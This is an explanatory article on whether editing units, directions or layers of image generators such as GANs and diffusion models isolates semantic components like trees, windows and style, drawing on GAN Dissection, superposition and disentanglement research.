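# Whether edits to individual layers of generative image models correspond to semantic components

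## How image generators work and what it means to edit one layer

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a neural network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed as they were.

The layer may have a part that represents trees, and the edit may have removed most of it. Or those 20 units may represent something simpler, such as the colour green or a leafy texture, and the trees shrink because they make up most of what is green and leafy in a picture of a church. Both explanations fit the result. Which is right, for this network and for the far larger ones that followed, depends partly on how image generators are built and on what exactly an edit changes.

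### Layers, units and weights

An image generator is a neural network that turns random noise, often with a text prompt, into an image through a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while a layer's outputs, called activations, vary from image to image. Researchers often treat several consecutive layers as a single unit, called a block.

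A convolutional layer, the kind the church network uses, slides many small filters over every position of its input. Each filter produces a small map, and each map is a unit. The layer that Bau's group edited has 512 units of 8 by 8 positions, or 32,768 numbers in total. The picture is 256 by 256 pixels, so each position corresponds to a patch about 32 pixels wide. Switching off a unit means setting its 64 numbers to zero.

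A meaningful quantity may correspond to a direction rather than a single unit. A direction is a weighted combination of units, just as north-east combines north and east on a map. The quantity may also be a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for all of these and for any other single number computed from the network's input, but most work on image generators reserves "unit" for one channel of a layer and uses "feature" as the general term.

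### Generators that draw in one pass

The church network is one half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. GAN training sets two networks against each other. The generator *G* turns a random vector *z* into a picture. The discriminator *D* takes a picture *x*, either a training photograph or a product of *G*, and outputs an estimate of the probability that it is a photograph. Training adjusts both networks on a single objective, which *D* pushes up and *G* pushes down:

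$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In theory, training ends when the generated pictures have the same distribution as the photographs. Making a new picture then requires only the generator and one pass through its layers. The church network takes 512 random numbers as input, and its 15 convolutional layers build the picture up from a grid of 4 by 4 positions. It was trained on 1.26 million unlabeled photographs of church exteriors, so if some units do represent trees, they came to do so without anyone specifying it.

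GANs are no longer the leading kind of generator. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as unstable to train and hard to scale beyond narrow sets of pictures, but still useful where speed and fine control matter more than following a prompt.

### Generators that remove noise step by step

Diffusion models took over because they are easier to train. The training procedure takes a real picture, mixes in random noise ε to a randomly chosen degree *t*, and gives the noisy result *x<sub>t</sub>* to a network that must predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

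$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

To draw a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats. A closely related method, flow matching, defines a straight path from a noise sample *x*<sub>0</sub> to a picture *x*<sub>1</sub> and trains the network to predict the velocity along it, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>. Straighter paths need fewer steps. Early diffusion models took hundreds or thousands of steps. Li, Yang and colleagues ran two recent models, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image, with 28 steps in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026).

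A model that generates a picture in 28 steps uses the same weights at every step, so each layer produces 28 sets of activations per picture. Anyone who edits those activations has to choose the steps as well as the layer.

Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. The encoder in Stable Diffusion, an openly released model from 2022, shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so the latent for that picture measures 64 by 64. The diffusion model works in this smaller space, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

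The denoising network comes in two main forms. The older is the U-Net, a convolutional network whose layers first shrink the grid of positions and then enlarge it. Skip connections carry activations from layers in the shrinking half to layers of the same size in the enlarging half, so fine detail can bypass the low-resolution middle layers. The newer form, the diffusion transformer, cuts the latent into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers all keep the same set of patches and exchange information between them by attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from the others. Wu and colleagues say the move to transformers happened because their quality improves more predictably with added computation than that of U-Nets.

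### How a prompt reaches the picture

A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word or word fragment. In Stable Diffusion these enter the U-Net through cross-attention. Every image position produces a query *Q*, every text vector produces a key *K* and a value *V*, and the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

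where *d* is the length of a key. The softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to one. A position whose query matches the key for "tree" thus receives mostly the value for "tree". This happens at many depths: SDXL-Turbo, a fast descendant of Stable Diffusion, has 24 cross-attention layers in the shrinking half of its U-Net, 10 in the middle and 36 in the enlarging half.

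In cross-attention, information flows only from text to image. Many diffusion transformers instead join the text and image tokens into one sequence and let each attend to the other, a design known as MM-DiT. The text vectors therefore also change from layer to layer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that they come to hold information about the current state of the picture. A search for the tree in such a model should therefore cover the text tokens as well as the image tokens.

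*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading text-to-image systems are diffusion transformers trained with flow matching. A minority generate images token by token, as language models write text, or combine the two methods. Wu and colleagues note that the behaviour of the strongest commercial systems can be observed, but their architecture is undisclosed. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Outside researchers cannot edit the layers of the models behind those tools, so most findings about layers come from models with public weights, above all Stable Diffusion and, more recently, FLUX.1. It is a guess that closed systems are organised the same way inside.

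### Four kinds of edit

People use "editing a layer" for several operations that support quite different conclusions.

The church experiment changed activations, using a method introduced in an earlier paper, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). The method splits the generator in two at the chosen layer. The first part, *h*, turns the random vector into that layer's activations, *r* = *h*(*z*), and the second part, *f*, turns those activations into the picture, *x* = *f*(*r*). Ablation sets chosen units to zero at chosen positions and runs *f* on the result, while insertion sets them to a fixed high value. The weights don't change, so the next picture is unaffected unless the edit is repeated. If ablation makes a tree disappear, the later layers must have depended on those activations to draw it, which a correlation between a unit and trees could not establish. Repeating the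 edit over thousands of pictures rules out a lucky example, but it does not show that the tree originated in that layer, since an earlier layer may have already determined that the tree would appear.

Activation edits also include patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and steering, which pushes them along a direction. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, a toolkit for such experiments, trained a steering edit on about a thousand examples to add spectacles to people and characters drawn by SDXL-Turbo. The edit worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net for the prompt "A photo of Simba", but worked best in the enlarging half for "A photo of Jack Sparrow". The demonstration covered only a handful of prompts, but it suggests that where an edit succeeds is not necessarily where the model stores the edited feature.

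Changing weights is more permanent than editing activations. A researcher might rewrite one layer so that a word in the prompt produces a different object, and the change then applies to every later picture. If the edit works, it shows that the layer can control the content. It is weaker evidence about what the layer held before, because the edit may have added a new association that overrides one stored elsewhere. The two methods can overlap, since forcing a unit to zero in every picture has the same effect as zeroing all the weights applied to its output.

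A third method gives different layers different inputs, without directly editing weights or activations. In the StyleGAN family of GANs, a code derived from the random vector feeds into every layer separately, so an experimenter can take the code for the early layers from one picture and the code for the late layers from another. In a diffusion model, an experimenter can similarly send one prompt to some cross-attention layers and a second prompt to the rest. If swapping the prompt at a few layers changes the object, those layers are where the model takes in information about the object. This doesn't show whether any unit or direction inside those layers represents the object. A layer could respond strongly to the word "tree" while spreading its effect over all its units.

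A new prompt or random vector changes the activations of every layer, so changing the input is not a layer edit. Researchers had edited GAN images this way for some years before *GAN Dissection*. Their results show what the generator as a whole can vary, but not which layers the variation comes from. Editing in commercial products usually works by changing the input too. Wu and colleagues report that within about a year most leading systems merged generation and editing into one model, which takes text alone to generate a picture and text plus a source picture to edit one. When such a system is asked to remove a tree, it generates a new picture from the source picture and the request.

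### Information that is present and information that is explicit

In a GAN like the church network, every layer contains the information needed to draw the tree, because the finished picture is computed entirely from that layer's output, as *f*(*r*). The same is true of the 512 random numbers at the start, which together with the weights determine every leaf, and of the pixels at the end. Bau and colleagues make this argument and conclude that researchers should ask how a layer encodes the tree, since asking whether it does is uninformative.

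Their test for an explicit encoding is whether the activations split into two groups, such that drawing the tree depends mainly on one group and hardly at all on the other. An encoding that fails this test is like a compressed photograph of a tree. The file contains the tree, but no single run of bytes represents it, and changing a few bytes is likely to damage the whole image. At the other extreme is a drawing program that stores the tree as a separate object. A layer may fall anywhere between the two. Researchers call a feature entangled when changing it alters several contents at once.

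Similarly, training a classifier to read "tree" off a layer's activations is limited evidence that the generator represents trees there, because the classifier may do computation that the generator never does. A conspicuous signal is also not necessarily important. Li and colleagues studied positions that draw a disproportionate share of attention in FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image, many of them at picture corners or at the boundary between text and image tokens. Several of their edits to these positions had little effect on the models' scores.

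An explicit encoding would not settle the dispute about the church either. Even if the 20 units form a clean group on which the trees depend, that group could still encode foliage colour. A semantic component is roughly a feature that controls one recognisable content across its varied appearances and little else, so calling the group one requires evidence about what else the units do.

The argument that a layer must contain everything holds only if the whole image has to pass through that layer, and diffusion models provide other routes. In a U-Net, skip connections bypass the middle layers, so ablating one of those layers may leave the tree in the image because the skip connections carried its outline. Most current transformers lack these long connections, according to Zeng and colleagues, but each layer adds its output to a running total that carries the image forward, so one layer's output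 need not contain the tree. Cross-attention also supplies the word "tree" from the prompt again at successive layers.

The sampler also works in repeated steps, each of which adjusts the current noisy latent by the network's prediction instead of replacing it. A tree sketched at step 5 is therefore already part of the input at step 6, even if an experimenter edits a layer in between. Later steps can redraw what a single edit removed. If ablating a layer in a diffusion model fails to remove the tree, the result is hard to interpret, because the layer may have had no part in drawing the tree, or it may have had a large part that another route compensated for.

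## What a layer feature must do to count as a semantic component

Saying that a feature "corresponds to trees" can mean anything from a loose statistical link to full control over the trees in a picture. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", describes a sense at the loose end, in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not that information has any effect. In that sense, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and every layer of the church generator represents every tree it draws.

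Stricter definitions add a causal requirement. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a part of a network as representing a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise says that raising or lowering a feature should change the behaviour tied to its concept. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that an activation must be able to misrepresent, as when a classifier's "tree" signal comes on for a photograph of a lamp post. A generator does not classify photographs, so the nearest equivalent is to force the signal on where the picture had no tree and see whether one appears.

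In pictures of churches, a unit for green foliage could satisfy all these definitions. Telling it from a unit for trees takes more conditions.

### Six conditions

Correlation means that the feature is active where the content is. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues measured it as an overlap, the intersection over union (IoU) of two areas:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \wedge s_c(x)|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t) \vee s_c(x)|}$$

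Here *r<sub>u</sub>*<sup>↑</sup> is the unit's map enlarged to the picture's size, *t* is a threshold, and *s<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the area that a separate segmentation network labels as content *c*. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, and the study accepted matches with scores above 0.05.

A feature has a causal effect on content if changing the feature changes the content. The same study measured this effect as the average area of the content with the chosen units forced on, minus the average area with them forced off. A feature can correlate with trees without affecting them if later layers never use it.

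Specificity means that an edit leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Switching off an entire layer of the church generator would remove the trees, but it would also remove the church.

An edit that removes an object is complete if it removes the whole object and its effects on the scene, such as its shadow and its reflection in a pond. When Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for chairs in a generator of conference rooms, the chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Completeness is in tension with specificity, the requirement that an edit leave other things unchanged, because an edit that changed only a tree's own pixels would leave its shadow on the wall. "Other things" therefore has to mean whatever would have looked the same if the tree had never been there.

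Generality means that the feature works across varied appearances and in unusual contexts. The dining-room unit matched tables that differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, but this shows only that the correlation is general. Showing that the unit's effect is general would require testing an edit on each variety of table.

Coherence means that whatever the edit adds or leaves behind fits the scene. Forcing on 20 door units in the church generator produced doors whose size, alignment and colour suited the building, but no door in the sky or on a tree. The insertion test cannot show whether those doors are missing because the edit is coherent or because the generator fails to generalise. People can imagine a door in the sky, but the generator may be unable to draw one because its training photographs had none.

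The table gives six imaginary features for trees. For any two of the conditions, at least one row passes one and fails the other.

| Imaginary feature | Correlation | Causal effect | Specificity | Completeness | Generality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong in every picture, but later layers draw no trees without it | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Marks every tree, but later layers ignore it | passes | fails | passes | fails | no effect to test | no effect to test |
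| Controls trees, and also the time of day | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Removes all of a tree except the stump | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Controls leafy trees, but not palms or bare trees | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Removes any tree, but leaves a grey patch in its place | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

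Overlap scores and changes in area, the standard measurements for generators, cover only correlation and causal effect.

### Green things and trees

Suppose a set of generated pictures contains 100 trees, 95 of them green, and five other green objects, all the same size. A unit that fires on green is active on the 95 green trees and the five other objects. There are 105 trees and green objects in total, so the unit's overlap with trees is 95/105, or 0.90.

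Assume also that later layers draw nothing where the unit's signal is missing. Ablating the unit then removes 95 of the 100 trees and five other things. Since 95% of what disappears is tree, the effect also looks specific. A true tree unit would score 1.0 and remove all 100 trees. The green unit's score of 0.90 is close to that, given that an actual table unit scored 0.34, and errors by the segmentation network could easily hide the difference. By the usual standards, the green unit would get the label "tree".

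In a set of 50 bare trees and 50 green awnings, the green unit fires on all the awnings and none of the trees, so its overlap with trees is zero, and ablating it removes no trees. The true tree unit still scores 1.0.

Ten thousand pictures of the original kind, in the same proportions, would give the same 0.90, because tests on ordinary images cannot separate contents that ordinarily occur together. Participants in a forum exchange about the church units later raised this weakness.

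Neuroscientists have the same problem. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a search for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not. The search may find a response to colour and mistake it for a response to ripeness. Their remedy is a variety that can be green when ripe, so that colour and ripeness vary independently. They define the sensitivity of a response *r* to a property *s* as

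$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

where *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about *s* and *I*(*s*;*r*) is the part of it that knowing *r* removes. On ordinary pictures the green unit is sensitive to trees. With colour held fixed, its output is fixed too, and it carries no information about trees.

Pohl and colleagues stress that such measures can mislead when the analysis leaves out a relevant property. Passing the awning test would rule out "green", but not "leafy texture" or "tall thing with a branching outline". Each of these needs its own set of pictures, because support for the claim that a unit means "tree" depends on which alternatives have been tested.

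These tests are harder to run on generators than on classifiers. A researcher can show a classifier any photograph, but a generator has to produce its own image of the bare tree. The church network takes no prompt, so researchers have to search its output for unusual cases. They can prompt a text-to-image model for a green awning, although it may draw one badly.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels. The fifth requires that editing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. The sixth requires the account of the feature to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. If the competing accounts of a feature are "tree" and "green", they make opposite predictions for an awning, so an edit to an awning would be evidence at the sixth level.

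### Grass, autumn trees, windows and style

A semantic component can control a part, property or relation as well as an object, since all of these are recognisable contents. Grass and fur are largely textures. People therefore have less room to disagree about whether a feature controls grass or only a grassy texture than they would with trees, but some room remains. Grass grows on the ground, turns yellow in a drought and continues behind a bench. A feature that handles all of this controls grass, while one that puts green blades on a wall as readily as on a lawn controls a texture. A fur feature that works on dogs, cats and coats could be a semantic component for the property "furry", but it would not be evidence of a component for "dog".

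Published counts of interpretable units often mix these cases. The overlap score comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which studied image-recognition networks. Its labels covered 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, but also 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. All of these were treated as concepts, so a unit for green would have counted as interpretable.

An orange autumn tree distinguishes a unit that tracks trees from one that tracks green. It also raises the question of how much variety a component must cover. Suppose a layer has separate features for summer trees, autumn trees and bare trees. None covers all trees, but together they may control trees perfectly. Whether to call them three narrow components or one component with three members is largely a matter of convenience. The claim should cover only the range tested, which may be as narrow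 as leafy trees beside churches.

Windows are a difficult case because the generator fills the gap when one is removed. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) describes an early attempt to remove windows from the output of a bedroom generator. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell whether activations in one layer lay on a window, then dropped all 200 units to which it gave positive weight. The network mostly stopped drawing windows and drew other objects in their place. When Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units, paintings replaced windows in some scenes.

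The painting is compatible with a window component. The units may have distinguished windows from other framed rectangles, while something else in the layer still produced a framed rectangle on that wall. The units could also have carried only brightness or the look of glass. Checking the daylight on the floor would help to decide, because it should disappear if the edit removed the window but not if it only changed the surface.

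Style has no location in the image, so an overlap score is useless for it. The specificity test still applies, so changing the style should leave the objects and layout unchanged. This can be hard to judge because painters have favourite subjects. A "Van Gogh" feature that adds cypresses could be entangled with content, or it could accurately capture how he painted. A style feature that passes the tests is a semantic component, but finding one doesn't show whether the layer has components for objects.

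### Units, directions and larger parts

These tests can be applied to a single unit, a direction, a subspace of several directions, or a whole layer, and the size of the candidate affects the result. A whole layer of the church generator passes the tests for causal effect and completeness but fails the test for specificity. A single unit may be more specific but control only part of the content. Bau and colleagues found that objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for sets of units.

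*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when single units deserve special attention. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix *M* and the next layer's weights by *M*<sup>−1</sup> changes the units but not the network's output, as long as nothing between the two layers treats units individually. In that case, there is no reason to expect the original units to be meaningful. Applying a non-linear function to each unit separately breaks this symmetry and makes features more likely to line up with units, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. The paper calls such units a privileged basis. It lists the units of convolutional networks as privileged, but not the running total to which transformer layers add their outputs. By that reasoning, single units are a more natural place to look for semantic components in the church GAN than in the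 running total of a diffusion transformer.

Experiments on recognition networks at first gave conflicting evidence on whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in a layer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most excited each and found that both sets appeared equally meaningful, which suggested that units have no special status. *Network Dissection* tested this idea by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant fall in both of the networks it rotated.

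Differences in how features were judged probably explain much of the disagreement. Top-scoring examples are a poor guide. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that scored highest on single coordinates of a language model, 82% of the sets that scored highest on random directions, and 14% of the sets picked at random. *Network Dissection* instead scored each unit over a whole labelled collection, so its result is better evidence that units can be special, at least in those networks and with colours and textures among the concepts.

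Many units are still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This can be a harmless result of the choice of coordinates. Suppose that one unit responds to trees and another to awnings. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both, but rotating back recovers the two signals exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example, without the trees, to make the same point. The remedy is to look for directions in the layer's activation space instead of single units.

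A less tractable cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. For example, a layer of two units could represent trees, doors and people as three directions 120 degrees apart. If only a tree is present, reading along the tree direction gives 1 and reading along each of the others gives −1/2, so setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If all three are present in equal strength, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty scene. The arrangement therefore works only because the features rarely occur together. No choice of two axes would give each feature its own unit, and zeroing a unit generally disturbs more than one feature.

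*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimised inputs to excite two units in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as strongly as possible. One unit reached an activation of 11.7, compared with a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, but produced butterfly-like shapes at one noise level and only noise at two others. Increasing the other unit's activation during generation produced no recognisable structure. Two units are too few to generalise to the rest of the layer, but they show that a strong activation does not always correspond to content that can be named.

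Some content may need more than one direction to represent. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes a two-dimensional subspace. Hue is a plausible counterpart in images because it is also circular. Moving along one direction in such a subspace would produce only some of the colours, which could look like a failure of generality.

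### Why good pictures do not guarantee separate parts

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that pictures alone cannot ensure that a network separates trees from walls internally, even if it draws churches well. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one underlying factor, such as the height of a tree, changes only one factor in the representation.

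The theorem starts with two or more independent random factors, *z* = (*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z<sub>d</sub>*), with density

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

It states that infinitely many invertible functions *f* exist such that *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, while

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0$$

almost everywhere, for all *i* and *j*. Every new factor thus depends on every old one.

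A generator might use two independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variance, one for the height of a tree and one for the colour of a wall. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers that are also independent and normally distributed, but each now affects both tree and wall. A second generator could take the new numbers, undo the rotation and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learning method trained only on the pictures cannot determine which generator made them, so a representation that separates the factors of one generator must mix those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help.

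The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data and arbitrary methods, but a particular network may still have separate parts. Real pictures have structure, and an architecture may favour solutions that fit it. Convolution, for example, processes neighbouring positions together, which may favour features for compact objects. Human labels are another way to avoid the theorem's limit. Bau and colleagues found their units with a segmentation network trained on labelled photographs, so their search was supervised even though the generator's training was not.

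Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods designed to separate factors and seven sets of mostly simple, artificial images. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random seed and the settings than on the method. They found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well. Researchers therefore have to test each generator's layers for semantic components, and the quality of its pictures is not evidence that they exist.

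### Modules in the sense of Besserve and colleagues

The theorem concerns factors that vary independently, but many contents of real pictures do not. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, mention skin and hair colour. They propose a definition that tolerates correlation and applies to the inside of a network. Let *E* be a group of units in a layer and *Ē* the rest of the layer. Let 𝒱 be the set of all activations that the layer can take as the random input varies, and let 𝒱<sub>E</sub> and 𝒱<sub>Ē</sub> be the corresponding sets for the two groups. The group *E* is modular if

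$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_E \times \mathcal{V}_{\bar{E}}$$

This means any state the group takes can occur with any state the rest of the layer takes. Some combinations may be rare, as long as none is impossible. Trees and greenness could belong to separate modules even if 95% of trees were green, provided the generator could also produce bare trees and green awnings.

If a group of units is modular, any change that keeps the group within its own range of values gives an image that the generator could have produced without the edit. Besserve and colleagues call such an edit faithful. Ablation is not guaranteed to be faithful, because setting 20 units to zero may create a state that never occurs in normal use. The resulting damage may then reveal more about that unusual state than about what the units do.

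Their own edits are closer to how the model is normally used. They generate two pictures, copy the activations of group *E* from the second into the first, and run the later layers to produce the edited picture. They choose the groups without labels by swapping one unit at a time, mapping which pixels change on average, and clustering units with similar maps.

Clustering the units of a variational autoencoder (another kind of image generator) trained on celebrity faces gave three groups: background, face and hair. To check stability, Besserve and colleagues ran the clustering twice, each time on two thirds of the units, with one third common to both runs. On that common third, the runs agreed on more than 90% of assignments with three groups and considerably fewer with four. Three groups were also the most stable choice in a GAN trained on the same faces, but one of them combined the eyes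 and mouth with the top of the head. The researchers describe the GAN's groups as less aligned with high-level concepts, but swapping them still produced good pictures.

The GAN result shows that a modular group need not be semantic, since it can be changed separately with coherent results and still control a combination that nobody would name. Clustering by which pixels change also favours content that stays in one place, as features do in cropped portraits, so it might work less well for trees, which can appear anywhere. A real layer has too many combinations of states to check them all, so modularity was judged in the experiments by how the hybrids looked and by statistical measures of image quality.

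Tests on BigGAN, a larger model trained on a thousand kinds of object, gave more evidence that the results generalize. Mixing the activations of a koala picture and a teddy-bear picture produced, among other images, a teddy bear in a tree. But in both BigGAN and a high-resolution face generator, what behaved like one module spanned more than one layer. Edits worked better when they covered two successive layers, and in the face generator they had no noticeable effect unless they covered both.

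### Doubts about units and layers as the parts

In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that neural networks in general do not naturally divide into the parts that engineers give them. Single units are often polysemantic, and so are attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a transformer layer. Whole layers appear too coarse to serve as natural units, and some representations in language models seem to extend over several layers. Most of this evidence comes from language models, so it is a reason for caution about image generators rather than direct evidence about them.

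Searching for directions assumes that a network represents contents by adding directions together, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that this is not true of every content in every model. Sparse autoencoders, the most popular way to find directions without labels, leave out part of the activations and can split one content among several features. By September 2026 these problems were better understood but not solved. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which separate training runs on the same network found different directions inside much the same subspaces. In such a case, the subspace is a better candidate for a part of the network than any one direction in it.

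Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated unit. The first definition would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second would exclude properties that networks have learned but people do not yet understand. They preferred the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to an existing generator, because the larger network may never be built.

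Failing to find a semantic component in an image generator is weak evidence that none exists. If no single unit in a layer passes the tests for "tree", a direction, a subspace or a group of units spread over two layers still might. A positive result depends less on knowing which of these is the network's natural unit. If editing a feature removes bare trees and their shadows but leaves green awnings alone, that feature has passed demanding tests.

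## Units that draw trees, doors and windows in early generators

Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala were among the first to try removing an object from a generator's pictures by switching off units. The generator in their 2015 paper, *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, produced 64-by-64-pixel pictures of bedrooms after training on about three million photographs. The researchers drew boxes by hand around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish activations inside the boxes from activations at random positions in the same pictures, and identified the 200 units with positive weights as window units. They generated new bedrooms with these units active and with them set to zero at every position.

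Some windows disappeared, and others turned into similar-looking objects, such as doors and mirrors. The pictures got worse, but the rooms kept much the same composition. Radford and colleagues concluded that the generator had done a good job of separating the scene from the objects in it.

The edit clearly had a causal effect on windows, although the researchers judged it by eye. The evidence that the units were specific to windows is weaker, because a weight barely above zero was enough to include a unit. Random positions in a bedroom also fall mostly on walls, floors and beds, so training did little to make the classifier separate windows from other bright rectangles.

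Three years later, *GAN Dissection* replaced the hand-drawn boxes with a segmentation network and the visual judgement with measured areas.

### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, a 2018 design, using generators that produced 256 by 256 pixel images. Each generator had learned one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. The first stage of their method, dissection, scores each unit in a layer by the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) between the area the unit marks and the area that a segmentation network gives a label such as "sofa".

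The threshold for marking an area matters, because a low one marks nearly the whole picture and a high one marks almost nothing. For unit *u* and content *c*, the method picks the value that makes the marked area most informative about the content:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

Here *I* is the information that the marked area and the content's area share, and *H* is the uncertainty about the two together. The ratio is 1 if each area determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

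The table unit that scored 0.34 was in layer 3 of the dining-room generator. A unit in layer 4 of the living-room generator scored 0.29 for sofas. In the dining-room layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 units in the living-room layer matched sofas. If the unit's area and the object's area are equal, a score of 0.34 means that about half of each lies inside the other. The overlap is incomplete partly because a map of 8 by 8 positions is too coarse to follow the outline of a sofa. The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that its average overlap with the correct labels was 0.234 for objects.

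To count as a match, a unit needed a pixel accuracy above 0.75 and an overlap above only 0.05. Accuracy is the share of pixels on which the unit and the segmentation network agree, including all the pixels where both find nothing, so it is easy to reach for small objects. The bar for overlap is low for large ones. If a unit's marked area covers a fraction *p* of the pixels and an unrelated content covers a fraction *q*, their expected overlap is

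$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

If a unit's marked area and the content each cover a tenth of the pixels, the score expected by chance is 0.053 and the accuracy is 0.82, so a unit unrelated to the content would pass both tests. If each covers only a hundredth of the pixels, the chance score is about 0.005, so a score of 0.05 is much stronger evidence of a relation. Position can also inflate the score. Ceilings are always at the top of the picture, so any unit active there will match ceilings to some degree.

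Bau and colleagues checked the labels against people's descriptions of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Five to nine online workers described the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, using one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters in a second round accepted 149 of those labels. In the five failures, people had judged the unit from 20 images, while the algorithm had used 1,000. One of these units seemed to detect sofas in its top 20 images but marked mostly ceilings in the larger sample. The people were arguably wrong in that case, which is another reason to distrust top-scoring examples. Dissection had no confident label for the remaining 47 units, partly because the segmentation network lacked suitable labels. One of them responded to the white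 bars above and below letterboxed photographs.

### Where the matching units are

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a write-up of a talk about the same work, gives counts for four layers of a living-room generator.

| Layer | Units | Match an object | Match a part | Match a material | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
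| 7 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

Layer 1 has two matches, both for the top of the ceiling, with scores of 0.10 and 0.07. They may reflect little more than position in the image. At that layer, the random input has passed through only one convolution, and no unit matches a whole object. In layer 4, nearly half of the units match something.

If this is the same generator that the online workers saw, dissection labelled 245 units in layer 4, but people described only 154 of them consistently. The other 90 or so had no obvious theme, which isn't surprising given how low the threshold for a label is.

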